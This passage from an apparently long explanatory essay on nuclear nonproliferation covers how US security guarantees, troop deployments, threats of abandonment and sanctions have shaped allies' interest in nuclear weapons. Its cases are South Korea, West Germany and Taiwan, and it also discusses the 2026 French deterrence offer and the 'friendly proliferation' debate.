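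The better test is whether each great power still restrains its own friends, and Russia's record on this has worsened. It supported every round of UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017. In March 2024, while buying North Korean shells for the war in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions. Later that year its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called North Korea's denuclearisation a closed issue. In 2025 Russia and China refused to recognise the return of UN sanctions on Iran. In a January 2026 Quincy Institute brief, Petrovics describes both countries as spoilers of sanctions they once backed. In the terms of the Harrow example, Moscow now needs its friends' help badly enough to accept the risks of their weapons.

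Some of the old restraint survives. No nuclear power has given a bomb to another state. When Russia announced in 2023 that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus, it said it would keep control of them and cited American weapons in Europe as a precedent. Both powers were still using the distinction they had settled on in 1966 between stationing weapons on an ally's territory and giving the ally control of them.

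China has at times behaved like a third partner in the cartel. It joined the NPT in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and took part in the Iran talks. But it had roughly 600 warheads at the start of 2025, about twice as many as five years earlier, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In a review of Coe and Vaynman's article, Macdonald asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as much as the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union had a strong reason to, because it wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. The nearest equivalents for China are Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all depend on American protection and could probably build a bomb within a few years. China therefore has an interest in the United States restraining them. It is less clear what China might offer in return, because its only treaty ally, North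 Korea, already has nuclear weapons.

Bell and colleagues (2023), in *The Washington Quarterly*, expect that the United States will find nonproliferation deals harder to make and keep, and will have to "pay more" for those it gets. Gheorghe's theory similarly predicts that three competing great powers will regulate the nuclear market less well than two did. Yet no new state has tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in 2006, a period that covers most of the deterioration in great-power relations. Either the theory is wrong about the effect of rivalry, or the effect is slow to appear because building a bomb takes a long time.

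## Security guarantees to allies

Japan, South Korea and Germany could each build nuclear weapons within a few years, and each has reason to fear a state that already has them. All three rely instead on a security guarantee from the United States. American officials have long expected such guarantees to convince allies that they don't need their own nuclear weapons. If an attack on Seoul might already lead to American nuclear retaliation, a South Korean arsenal would add less to the country's safety, and building it would still cost money and risk sanctions.

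A security guarantee works only if the ally believes it, and the ally needs more convincing than the enemy does. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* quotes Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the 1960s, as saying that five percent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that the Europeans needed ninety-five percent. An enemy risks destruction if it wrongly thinks the United States is bluffing, and an ally runs the same risk if it wrongly trusts the American promise.

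### What makes the promise believable

A president would have to keep the promise to use nuclear weapons in an ally's defense after deterrence had failed. Threatening nuclear war on behalf of Paris carries little risk in peacetime. But once Soviet troops were in Paris, a nuclear strike would not undo the invasion and might lead the Soviet Union to destroy New York. A president might then prefer to do nothing, and both the ally and the enemy can foresee this. No court or world government could force the United States to keep its promise.

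The treaties promise less than people often assume. NATO's treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but leaves each member to take "such action as it deems necessary". The 1953 treaty with South Korea commits each side to act according to its constitutional processes. Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because an ally that is certain of rescue may pick fights. Some scholars think a public treaty is credible anyway, since a government that broke it would lose its reputation with every other ally. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) is less confident and argues that allies look for something more tangible.

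Lanoszka argues that allies judge a security guarantee more by the conventional troops the protector stations on their soil than by any nuclear weapons it keeps there. To invade an ally that hosts American troops, an enemy would have to kill Americans, which would make it hard for Washington to stay out of the war. The troops can also help defend the ally, and they give the protector some control over it because the two armies plan together. If the protector suddenly withdraws many of its troops, Lanoszka expects the ally to start looking into building its own nuclear weapons.

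The United States also signals its commitment by deploying nuclear weapons in allied countries. *Still a useful myth?* (Desmaele, 2025) reports that five European countries host roughly 100 American bombs. Allied aircraft would deliver some of them in a war, but the United States keeps custody until then. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) examines the charge by China and Russia that such arrangements undermine nonproliferation. Consulting allies is easier than stationing weapons on their territory. NATO has had a nuclear planning committee since the 1960s, and the United States and South Korea set up a Nuclear Consultative Group in 2023. These bodies let allies see and comment on the plans, but the American president still decides whether to fire.

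### When a threatened state builds the bomb

A guarantee also affects whether an enemy dares to stop the ally from building a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) includes this effect in a theory that sets two conditions for a state to build one. The state must be willing, meaning that the security it would gain from a bomb is worth more than the programme costs. It must also have the opportunity, meaning that its enemies would lose more by attacking the programme than by letting it succeed.

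The example of Velia, the imaginary small state with a hostile neighbour, shows how the conditions interact. Suppose a weapons programme costs Velia 4, and the neighbour would lose power worth 8 if Velia had a bomb. Harrow, the great power, can offer Velia a security guarantee.

| Harrow's guarantee | Value of a bomb to Velia | Neighbour's cost of attacking the programme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
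| None | 10 | 5 | Velia wants a bomb, but the neighbour would attack first |
| Half believed | 6 | 9 | Velia wants a bomb and can build it |
| Fully believed | 2 | 12 | Velia could build a bomb but has no reason to |

An ally with a half-believed guarantee may build a bomb that it could not have built with no guarantee. Healey's percentages suggest that this is a real danger. If a little credibility is enough to deter an enemy, a doubtful guarantee may still protect an ally's weapons programme even if it no longer reassures the ally. Something like this happened with Pakistan, which Debs and Monteiro count as a loose ally of the United States. Pakistan completed its bomb while the United States needed its help in Afghanistan.

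Debs and Monteiro conclude that only two kinds of threatened states have acquired nuclear weapons. Some were strong enough relative to their enemies to deter a preventive attack. Others had an ally they did not fully trust, or whose protection did not cover everything they cared about. Debs and Monteiro find no case of a weak state acquiring nuclear weapons without a nuclear-armed protector.

The theory also predicts how a protector can respond to an ally that wants a bomb. A weak ally would be exposed to attack if the protector left, so the protector can stop it by threatening to leave. A strong ally could build a bomb without the protector, so the protector has to either offer it more (troops, weapons, firmer pledges) or accept the bomb.

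An ally's trust is as hard to measure independently as its fear of an enemy. In the 1950s, West Germany and France both doubted that the United States would risk its cities for them, but only France built a bomb. The theory is more useful when a visible event, such as a troop withdrawal, changes an ally's confidence.

### What the statistics can show

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical comparison of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It concludes that guarantees make states significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Dan Reiter's 2014 article on security commitments also argues that protection can lower an ally's incentive to build a bomb.

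Raw counts seem to contradict the idea that security guarantees discourage allies from seeking nuclear weapons. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons after 1945, and more than half of them were aligned with the United States. Five of the United States' fourteen NATO allies had considered the bomb by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact.

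These counts are misleading because great powers tend to give guarantees to states that face serious threats. Imagine 100 states, of which 25 face a serious threat. Without protection, 40 percent of the threatened states and 4 percent of the safe ones would start a weapons programme. A guarantee cuts the rate among threatened states to 20 percent. If a great power protects 20 of the 25 threatened states and none of the safe ones, 4 of the 20 protected states start programmes, as do 5 of the 80 unprotected states (2 threatened and 3 safe). Protected states then appear about three times as likely as unprotected ones to seek the bomb, although the guarantee halved the risk for every state that received it.

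The bias can also exaggerate a treaty's effect. If a protector refuses to sign until a state gives up its nuclear plans, the treaty gets credit for a decision the state had already made. Statisticians can adjust for rivals, wealth and past wars, but not for what a government privately intended when it asked for protection.

Sukin also objects that most of these studies treat a formal defence pact as the guarantee. A pact can stay in force for decades while the ally's trust in it rises and falls. South Korea has had the same treaty since 1953, but its interest in a bomb has changed a great deal.

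### South Korea's secret programme

In January 1968 North Korean commandos nearly reached the presidential residence in Seoul before police stopped them. Two days later North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. The United States, by then deep in the Vietnam War, did not retaliate for either. In 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to provide most of the troops for their own defence, and in 1970 he told South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, that the United States would withdraw a division. Park, who had sent South Korean soldiers to fight in Vietnam partly to prevent such a withdrawal, objected strongly. By the spring of 1971 about 20,000 of some 60,000 American troops had left.

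Park's government began secret weapons work soon afterwards. It negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium, and with Canada for a heavy-water reactor. American officials paid little attention until India's nuclear test in May 1974, when they began to look harder at who was buying such equipment. By the end of that year the embassy in Seoul had concluded that South Korea was in the early stages of a weapons programme. Intelligence analysts thought it could have a few bombs within about ten years.

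Washington applied pressure in stages. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 but kept its contract for a French reprocessing plant. Saigon fell a week later, and in June President Park told American journalists that South Korea would do everything it could to build nuclear weapons if it lost American protection. American officials then tied the plant to the loans and licences that South Korea needed for its nuclear power stations. Canada also pressed Seoul to give the plant up. In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that the whole relationship, including security, was at stake. South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976.

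A year later Jimmy Carter became president, having promised in his campaign to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. South Korean interest in a bomb revived. Lanoszka reports that in mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could solve the problem by giving South Korea the nuclear umbrella that Japan already had. This baffled the ambassador, because South Korea had a defence treaty with the United States and, unlike Japan, had American nuclear weapons on its soil. But the troops were leaving, and some senior South Korean officials apparently no longer relied on the treaty or the weapons.

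American generals and members of Congress opposed the withdrawal, and new intelligence suggested that North Korea's army was much larger than previously thought. Carter suspended the plan in 1979 after only about 3,000 troops had left. Park's intelligence chief shot him dead that October. Chun Doo-hwan, who then took power in a coup, needed American recognition and wound down most of the remaining weapons work. Lanoszka notes that violations of the safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

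### Which part of American policy worked

The treaty and the American nuclear weapons stationed in South Korea cannot explain the changes in Seoul's interest in its own nuclear weapons, because both were there throughout. Changes in US troop levels fit the timing better. Seoul worked on nuclear weapons after the first troop withdrawal, its interest rose again when Carter planned a second, and the worst of the scare passed once he gave up the plan. In 1991, the United States removed its last nuclear weapons from South Korea but kept most of its troops there, and Seoul did not start a new programme. This also fits Lanoszka's view, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The Cold War was ending and Moscow and Beijing were opening relations with Seoul, so South Korea may have had less reason to want nuclear weapons anyway.

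Park gave up the French plant in January 1976 because of American threats, not reassurance. He did so within weeks of the sharpest American warnings, when the fall of Saigon had made American promises look less reliable. Debs and Monteiro's theory fits this case well. South Korea was then the weaker side on the peninsula and needed American protection, so a threat to withdraw it could make Park give up the plant.

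Lanoszka credits economic and technological pressure more than military threats for stopping South Korea's programme. He argues that threatening to abandon an ally that already fears abandonment gives it another reason to want a bomb. South Korea needed American loans and reactors whatever it thought of the alliance, and its programme was still at an early stage, which made it more vulnerable to pressure. The records don't show which threats mattered more, because American officials made the economic and military threats together. At most, the sequence of events suggests that troop levels affected how much Seoul wanted a bomb, and that threats determined how far it got. The threats alone did not end its interest, as the 1977 scare showed.

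### Fear of being abandoned, and fear of being dragged in

Surveys avoid part of the selection problem, because a researcher can ask the same people about different hypothetical situations. In one survey, conducted between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts in sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for a national nuclear weapon from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). They then rated it again for several scenarios, presented in random order.

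| Scenario | Average support |
|---|---|
| Present situation | 1.9 |
| Their country doubles its defence spending over five years | 2.06 |
| Washington will defend them only if they spend more | 2.18 |
| Washington refuses to defend them, or withdraws its troops | 2.35 |

Respondents' support for a bomb rose by about a quarter when they imagined losing all American protection, more than when they imagined a demand for money, but most still opposed one. Nearly half named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not seeking a bomb. The sample was small and does not represent European elites as a whole. Some respondents may also have exaggerated their support in the hope of discouraging Washington from leaving, in which case the true effect is smaller.

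South Korean experts seem more likely to change their minds. In a 2024 survey by the political scientist Victor Cha, 53 percent opposed nuclear weapons for their country, but a majority favoured them if an "America First" president who disparaged allies returned to the White House, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

Sukin argues that a guarantee can also fail because the ally believes it too much. Most of the destruction in a war to defend an ally would be on the ally's territory, so the protector may be more willing to escalate. The protector may also act more harshly than the threatened country would like, to impress its other allies. Steps that show resolve, such as moving nuclear weapons closer to the front, make accidents more likely. An ally that worries about these risks may want its own weapons to have more say. British ministers used this argument in the 1950s, when they wanted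 a hydrogen bomb partly to restrain impatient Americans.

In the spring of 2021, Sukin tested whether a firm American security guarantee makes people in Britain want to spend less on their country's own weapons. The 1,233 participants read about a Russian attack on a NATO member, and Sukin varied how credible the American commitment was. Sukin found little sign of this effect. A firm commitment made people more afraid of an American-led war and more willing to invest in British nuclear forces. In an earlier experiment in South Korea, Sukin also found that a highly credible guarantee could increase support for a South Korean bomb.

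Sukin considers Britain a hard test because its public is relatively comfortable with military force and its government is close to Washington. Britain is also an unusual case because it already has nuclear weapons. Modernising an arsenal breaks no treaty and brings no sanctions, and people who support it might not support building a first one. The finding is therefore better evidence of public fears than of future government policy.

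Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* draws on a 2025 survey of foreign-policy elites in 24 allied countries, along with Israel and Taiwan, and reports that allies fear entrapment (being drawn into a protector's war) as much as abandonment (being left undefended). This makes them harder to reassure, because bombers and missiles that reduce one fear can increase the other. Giving allies a larger part in planning might ease both, but protectors dislike sharing decisions that they may have to make in minutes. Albessard (2026) argues on similar grounds against enlarging the American arsenal to reassure allies, because their main worry is whether the United States would defend them at all, and more warheads would not resolve it.

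### Seoul and Tokyo

On 16 August 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to scale back military exercises with South Korea. He called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful" and complained that Seoul had declined to help denuclearise Iran, according to ABC News' *Trump orders Pentagon to scale back joint exercises with South Korea* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Gallup Korea asked 1,001 adults whether their country should have nuclear weapons. 65 percent said yes and 30 percent said no, according to *民調：逾60%韓國人支持韓國擁有核武器* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The order probably did not create that majority, because South Korean polls have found similar ones for more than a decade.

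South Korea's government says it has no plans for a bomb, citing the risk of sanctions. The main opposition party promised in September to look for ways to strengthen nuclear deterrence, according to The Korea Times' *PPP floor leader to seek ways to bolster nuclear deterrence* (2026). In January 2023, then-president Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea could build its own nuclear weapons. Three months later, Washington agreed to the new consultative group, and Yoon reaffirmed the country's commitment to the NPT. Yoon's statement had helped win a stronger guarantee, and other allies almost certainly noticed.

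Specialists now disagree about how much further the United States should go to protect South Korea. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official who had co-chaired the consultative group, told a symposium in Seoul in July 2026 that a South Korean bomb would bring long-term pain and risk. He preferred to strengthen American protection with nuclear cruise missiles on American submarines, and ruled out both returning nuclear weapons to the peninsula and NATO-style sharing. Sohn and Lee (2026), in *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, object that this leaves every part of the operation in American hands. They want the allies to decide separately which weapons Washington assigns to Korea, where it keeps them, and who would deliver them. Bahk (2026), in *US unlikely to send tactical nuclear weapons back to Korean Peninsula*, does not expect the United States to bring back the bombs it withdrew in 1991.

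South Korea is also building nuclear-powered submarines, which it plans to run on low-enriched uranium. The first is due to launch in the mid-2030s. Naval fuel is hard to inspect because a submarine can keep it at sea for months. In November, the South Korean government said the IAEA's first report was positive about its cooperation (Jung, 2026, *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*). The project gives South Korea more experience with nuclear fuel, but no weapons material.

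Debs and Monteiro's theory implies that South Korea is harder to keep from seeking nuclear weapons now than it was in 1975. It is far richer than North Korea and has much better conventional forces, so a US threat to withdraw would worry it less. Added commitments are therefore more promising than threats, but in August the United States cut back one of its visible commitments.

Unlike South Korea, Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants. It also has a public that remembers Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 1967 its governments have held to three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to make them and not to let them into the country. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, declined to promise that a coming review of defence strategy would keep the principles. The ban on letting weapons in is the most vulnerable of the three, because American nuclear weapons could not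 enter Japanese ports or bases without breaking it. Relaxing it would strengthen the American guarantee without giving Japan its own nuclear weapons. *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (Asagiri, 2026) describes a meeting in Seoul on 16 November 2026 at which Japanese and South Korean lawmakers discussed how to reduce nuclear dangers while depending on American weapons.

### Warsaw, Berlin and the French offer

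Doubts about Washington have mostly led European governments to look for a second protector. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including nuclear ones. Its president, Karol Nawrocki, went further in February 2026 and said Poland should begin work on nuclear defences. In Germany, Friedrich Merz called for nuclear talks with France and Britain shortly before becoming chancellor in 2025. Building a bomb would violate Germany's obligations under both the NPT and the 1990 treaty on reunification.

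France made its offer in March 2026, when President Macron set out a policy of "forward deterrence" at a submarine base in Brittany. The policy involves new infrastructure, communications, early warning and intelligence links with allies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. In July, Höller's *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (2026) reported that a French Rafale jet able to carry nuclear weapons had spent time at Nörvenich air base near Cologne. By October, ten European countries were working with Paris, according to Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check* (2026).

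The French promise has the same weakness as the American one. A French president would have to risk the destruction of Paris to defend Warsaw, with roughly 300 warheads against Russia's thousands, and would decide alone. Geography makes the promise slightly more credible, because a Russian army in Poland would threaten France more directly than it would the United States. But France has no counterpart to the tens of thousands of American troops in Europe, which Lanoszka thinks matter most. The Center for Security Studies, in *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), considers the offer valuable but thinks its success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns that poor coordination could send Moscow mixed signals and increase doubts about American protection.

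Macron's offer may also not last. He leaves office in 2027, and a successor could withdraw it, which is why *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) treats it as a race against French politics. European allies already worry about how each American election will affect their security, and they would now have to worry about French elections too.

### Whether Washington should let its friends arm

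A few American analysts think the United States should stop trying to keep its allies from building nuclear weapons. Under the policy they call "friendly proliferation", Washington would let a trusted ally build a bomb, or even help it do so. Supporters argue that nuclear-armed allies could defend themselves, which would keep the United States out of smaller regional wars and free its forces to deal with China. In *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance*, Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) see the beginnings of a new debate over American grand strategy.

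For *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities about how their circles viewed the idea. Twenty-one said the view was negative, 15 said it was mixed or becoming more favourable, four said it was positive, and two said nobody discussed it. Chevreuil calls the opponents a majority, though 21 is exactly half. The experts also understood "friendly proliferation" differently. Thirty-two took it to mean an ally building its own arsenal, five an ally staying a few months short of having one, and four a larger allied role in using American weapons. Official policy has not changed. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, once wrote that the balance of power against China must sometimes come before nonproliferation, but in office he has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" allies acquiring nuclear weapons, particularly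 in Europe.

Dalton (2026) argues in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* that allies with their own nuclear weapons would not keep the United States out of their wars. As long as American troops stayed in Japan, a nuclear crisis between Japan and China would put them in danger, and Washington would have less control over the crisis. An ally might also behave recklessly. In 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol sent drones over Pyongyang, allegedly to provoke an attack that would justify martial law at home. Countries also tend to keep their arsenals even if they stop being friendly. Washington had overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme, and technology from it later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

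An ally that decided to build nuclear weapons would be in the most danger before the first bomb was ready. Its enemies would have reason to attack or sabotage the programme, American law would require sanctions, and a democratic government would probably have to win an election before the work was finished. A bomb would also save little money. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told Europeans in January 2026 that defending themselves without the United States would take 10 percent of GDP, rather than the 5 percent they had promised. Dalton does not expect Washington to be able to choose which countries get the bomb. A German bomb would make a Polish one more likely, and Russia and China could start helping their own allies build nuclear weapons.

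Dalton's case is strongest on these transitional dangers, which supporters of nuclear weapons for allies tend to skip. It is weaker on whether an ally would end up worse off. Dalton asks allies to compare a bomb with the protection they have now, and the answer depends on how much they value that protection. An ally that expects the United States to leave anyway loses little by angering it. Dalton concedes that allies have probably already factored in an American departure, and that Washington can no longer coerce them as easily by threatening to leave.

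## Threats against allies: abandonment and sanctions

A government that protects an ally can threaten to bring its troops home, or to cut off aid, arms and reactor fuel, if the ally keeps working on a bomb. South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976 under this kind of pressure. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) argues that protection may not be enough without such a threat. Even if an American promise looks strong today, an ally cannot know whether it will hold in twenty years, so an ally in a dangerous region may want a bomb as insurance.

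Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this persuasive, partly because it explains why so many states explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite American protection. Gerzhoy counts 12 such states among the 27 that the United States protected during the Cold War. Several, including West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, had large American garrisons and American nuclear weapons on their soil at the time.

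### When a threat to leave works

Lanoszka objects that threatening South Korea gives a frightened ally another reason to want a bomb, and the same objection applies here. Gerzhoy answers that the protector must also promise to stay, or even to do more, if the ally gives up its programme. This promise is the coercive assurance that every threat needs. The ally must also depend heavily on the protector's army, or it will not care enough about losing that support.

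The example of Velia, the imaginary small state, shows why both of them are partly right. Suppose that protection by Harrow, its great-power ally, is worth 10 to Velia, and that a bomb is worth 3 after subtracting its cost. Velia will give up its programme only if doing so raises its chance of protection by more than 30 percentage points.

| What Harrow does | Chance of protection if Velia stops | Chance of protection if Velia continues | Velia's choice |
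|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no threat | 80% | 70% | Continues |
| Threatens to leave, and Velia believes it will stay if obeyed | 80% | 20% | Stops |
| Threatens to leave, and Velia concludes that it may go anyway | 40% | 20% | Continues |

Harrow's threat is equally believable in the last two rows, but it fails in the last one because Velia no longer trusts the promise attached to it. In practice the failure would be worse than the table shows, because a bomb is more valuable to a state that expects to have to defend itself alone.

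So Harrow has to convince Velia that it will lose Harrow's protection if it seeks the weapon and keep it if it does not. Miller complains that Gerzhoy does not say how much reassurance is enough, such as how many troops the protector must station with the ally and what kind of consultation it must offer.

Lanoszka expects most protectors to get the balance wrong. He prefers economic and technological pressure, which does not make the ally easier to invade. Both men tested their views against the same fifteen years of West German history, which they interpreted very differently.

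### What Bonn wanted

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil. In return the Western allies ended their occupation and let West Germany into NATO. The promise did not cover weapons made in another country. Adenauer also told President Kennedy that he believed the promise bound West Germany only as long as circumstances stayed the same. He claimed that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in 1954, had agreed, but a 1962 State Department study could not confirm this.

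Circumstances seemed to change in July 1956, when the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the American army by a third. Adenauer protested to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would be out of Germany within four years. In October he moved his minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, to the defence ministry, and by the end of 1957 West Germany had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France, and West Germany did not try again.

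Lanoszka attributes the project to fear of an American withdrawal. He points out that Bonn's relations with Moscow had been improving, so a growing Soviet threat cannot explain the timing. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) puts more weight on equality with Britain and France, and on the prospect of a nuclear war on German soil that Germans could not control. (A 1955 NATO exercise had simulated such a war, with more than five million West German casualties.) These motives are hard to separate, because a government that trusted Washington completely would have had less reason to mind its lower rank.

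West Germany may also never have wanted its own bomb very much. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* argues that researchers have exaggerated its ambitions by treating joint projects with allies as evidence that it wanted an independent arsenal, and by combining what Bonn may have intended in the 1950s with the nuclear industry it built in the 1960s. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence estimated in 1966 that this industry could produce enough material for a weapon within two years.

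American officials looked hard for a German weapons programme and did not find one. The embassy in Bonn reported in July 1962 that there was no deliberate intention to start one, though some German leaders kept the possibility at the back of their minds. An intelligence estimate in June 1963 likewise found no sign of plans for an independent force. Kennedy was worried nonetheless, and in September 1962 he told Britain's defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if Germany began a weapons programme the United States "might even have to 'haul out'" of Europe, according to a record in the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. This shows that a president was willing to consider abandonment as a punishment, but Kennedy was speaking to a British minister, and the warning could count as coercion only if it reached Bonn.

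### Whether threats made West Germany sign

Gerzhoy's most important evidence is a February 1968 American transcript of a conversation between Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat sent as an envoy by Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger. Rostow said that if West Germany refused the NPT and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed before it finished building them. Gerzhoy concludes that West German leaders then faced pressure they could not withstand. He also builds on the work of the historians Marc Trachtenberg and Hans-Peter Schwarz, Adenauer's biographer.

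Lanoszka responds that Barzel's memorandum to Kiesinger about the same meeting apparently left out Rostow's threat. West Germany had already decided against a national arsenal, so Rostow was warning against something it did not plan to do. The Johnson administration had chosen to win West Germany over through patience and friendly persuasion. Kiesinger, whom Rostow was supposedly coercing, never signed the treaty.

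Trachtenberg also argues that Washington helped push Adenauer out of office in 1963 after he signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle. Lanoszka replies that Adenauer, who was in his eighties, had already agreed to step down as part of a 1961 coalition deal.

In the 1960s Washington repeatedly threatened to withdraw troops from West Germany, but mostly over money rather than nuclear weapons. The six American divisions there spent dollars locally, which drained American gold reserves, and Washington wanted Bonn to "offset" the cost by buying American weapons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told his West German counterpart that he was making no threats, but that the United States could not accept the loss of gold if the payments stopped. Bonn promised to pay and then fell behind. In the first year of one agreement it paid $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion. In 1967 the two governments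 and Britain reached a compromise that allowed the United States to bring home 35,000 personnel.

Threats to withdraw troops could not get Bonn to pay its bills on time, so they were unlikely to get it to renounce nuclear weapons. West German officials could see that the United States had its own reasons to stay, because a withdrawal would have exposed the rest of Western Europe to the Soviet army. But the 1967 compromise is also a difficult case for Lanoszka, who expects troop withdrawals to revive an ally's interest in nuclear weapons, because West Germany started no new programme. He could reply that his theory concerns sudden, one-sided withdrawals, whereas Bonn had negotiated this one.

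German papers show what harm officials expected if West Germany refused to sign the treaty. By 1968 the governing coalition was deeply split. Strauss, now finance minister, had told Kiesinger that he would fight the treaty because he feared it would leave Germany "boxed in" (Payne 2026, *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*). Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic foreign minister, wanted to sign because he thought a refusal would ruin his attempt to improve relations with Eastern Europe. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office what would happen if West Germany did not sign.

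The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* publishes some of the replies. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's disarmament commissioner, thought the damage would be "objectively low" and expected some annoyance among American Democrats. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, expected a severe test if West Germany's refusal caused the treaty to fail, but thought the country could get through it. If Rostow had made a credible threat seven months earlier to abandon West Germany, either these men had not heard of it or they did not believe it.

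However, both ambassadors wanted the treaty to fail, so they had reason to play down the cost of refusing it. Hauber (1968), in *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor*, disagreed with them, and the Foreign Office could not agree on a position. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr thought that offending "our protector, the United States" would be serious, and that it would also isolate West Germany from its other allies. American officials had expected such worries. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a background paper for Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral, said that the Germans saw little benefit in the treaty but knew the pressure to sign would be tremendous.

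The superpowers had also made concessions. They let Euratom, the European nuclear agency, carry out inspections in West Germany on the IAEA's behalf, because Bonn feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also limited the treaty's first term to 25 years. These concessions did not break the coalition's deadlock, which ended when the election of 28 September 1969 made Brandt chancellor without the Christian Democrats. He signed the treaty two months after the election. By then the Nixon administration had largely stopped pressing West Germany to sign, and according to one American document, the absence of pressure had calmed German opposition.

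Lanoszka better explains why West Germany signed the Nonproliferation Treaty when it did. Brandt had won an election and wanted better relations with the East. Gerzhoy is more convincing about why Bonn had so few choices. Even Kiesinger admitted that one can do nothing against a superpower. West German leaders already knew, without Rostow telling them, that a national bomb would endanger the alliance, and a threat that everyone already understands leaves few records in the archives. Gerzhoy's claim is therefore hard to refute, but the February 1968 transcript is also weaker evidence for it than he suggests.

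### Taiwan

Taiwan is a clearer test, because the United States did abandon it, at least formally. Taiwan's government began planning a weapons programme after China's 1964 nuclear test. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India used to make the plutonium for its 1974 device. It also began building a laboratory to reprocess the fuel. In 1976 and 1977 the United States demanded that it stop, and Taiwan promised to give up reprocessing and dismantled the laboratory.

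At the end of 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing instead of the one in Taipei. The last American troops left Taiwan in 1979, and the defence treaty lapsed soon afterwards. During the 1980s Taiwanese scientists secretly resumed some of the work. One of them, Chang Hsien-yi, was an informant for the CIA, which brought him to the United States in January 1988. American officials then insisted that Taiwan close the reactor, and it did within months.

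Washington therefore stopped Taiwan's nuclear programme twice, once with a defence treaty in force and once without. By 1988 it had no garrison on the island to withdraw, but it still sold Taiwan weapons and supplied fuel for the nuclear power stations that produced a large part of its electricity. This fits Lanoszka's view that economic and technological pressure works better than threats to abandon an ally. Taiwan and South Korea both resumed suspicious nuclear work after Washington had made them stop, which supports his warning that forcing a state to give up a programme does not remove its reasons for wanting a bomb.

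### Sanctions that work without being imposed

Miller asks why the allies in these cases started nuclear weapons programs if the United States could force them to stop. Some may have hoped to keep the work secret, or to trade it for more American help. Miller suspects that West Germany did not expect harsh treatment, because the United States had no reputation for punishing allies until the 1970s.

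Congress wrote sanctions into law in the 1970s. The Symington and Glenn amendments of 1976 and 1977 required the president to cut off economic and military aid to states that imported certain enrichment or reprocessing technology, and to non-nuclear states that set off a nuclear device. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities a condition of most American nuclear exports. A president could sometimes waive the penalties, but had to do so openly, and any government considering a bomb could learn the penalties in advance. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's doctoral dissertation, finds that the Chinese and Indian tests had made American officials fear that each new nuclear state would lead others to follow. They came to believe that they had to oppose all nuclear weapons programmes, including those of friendly states.

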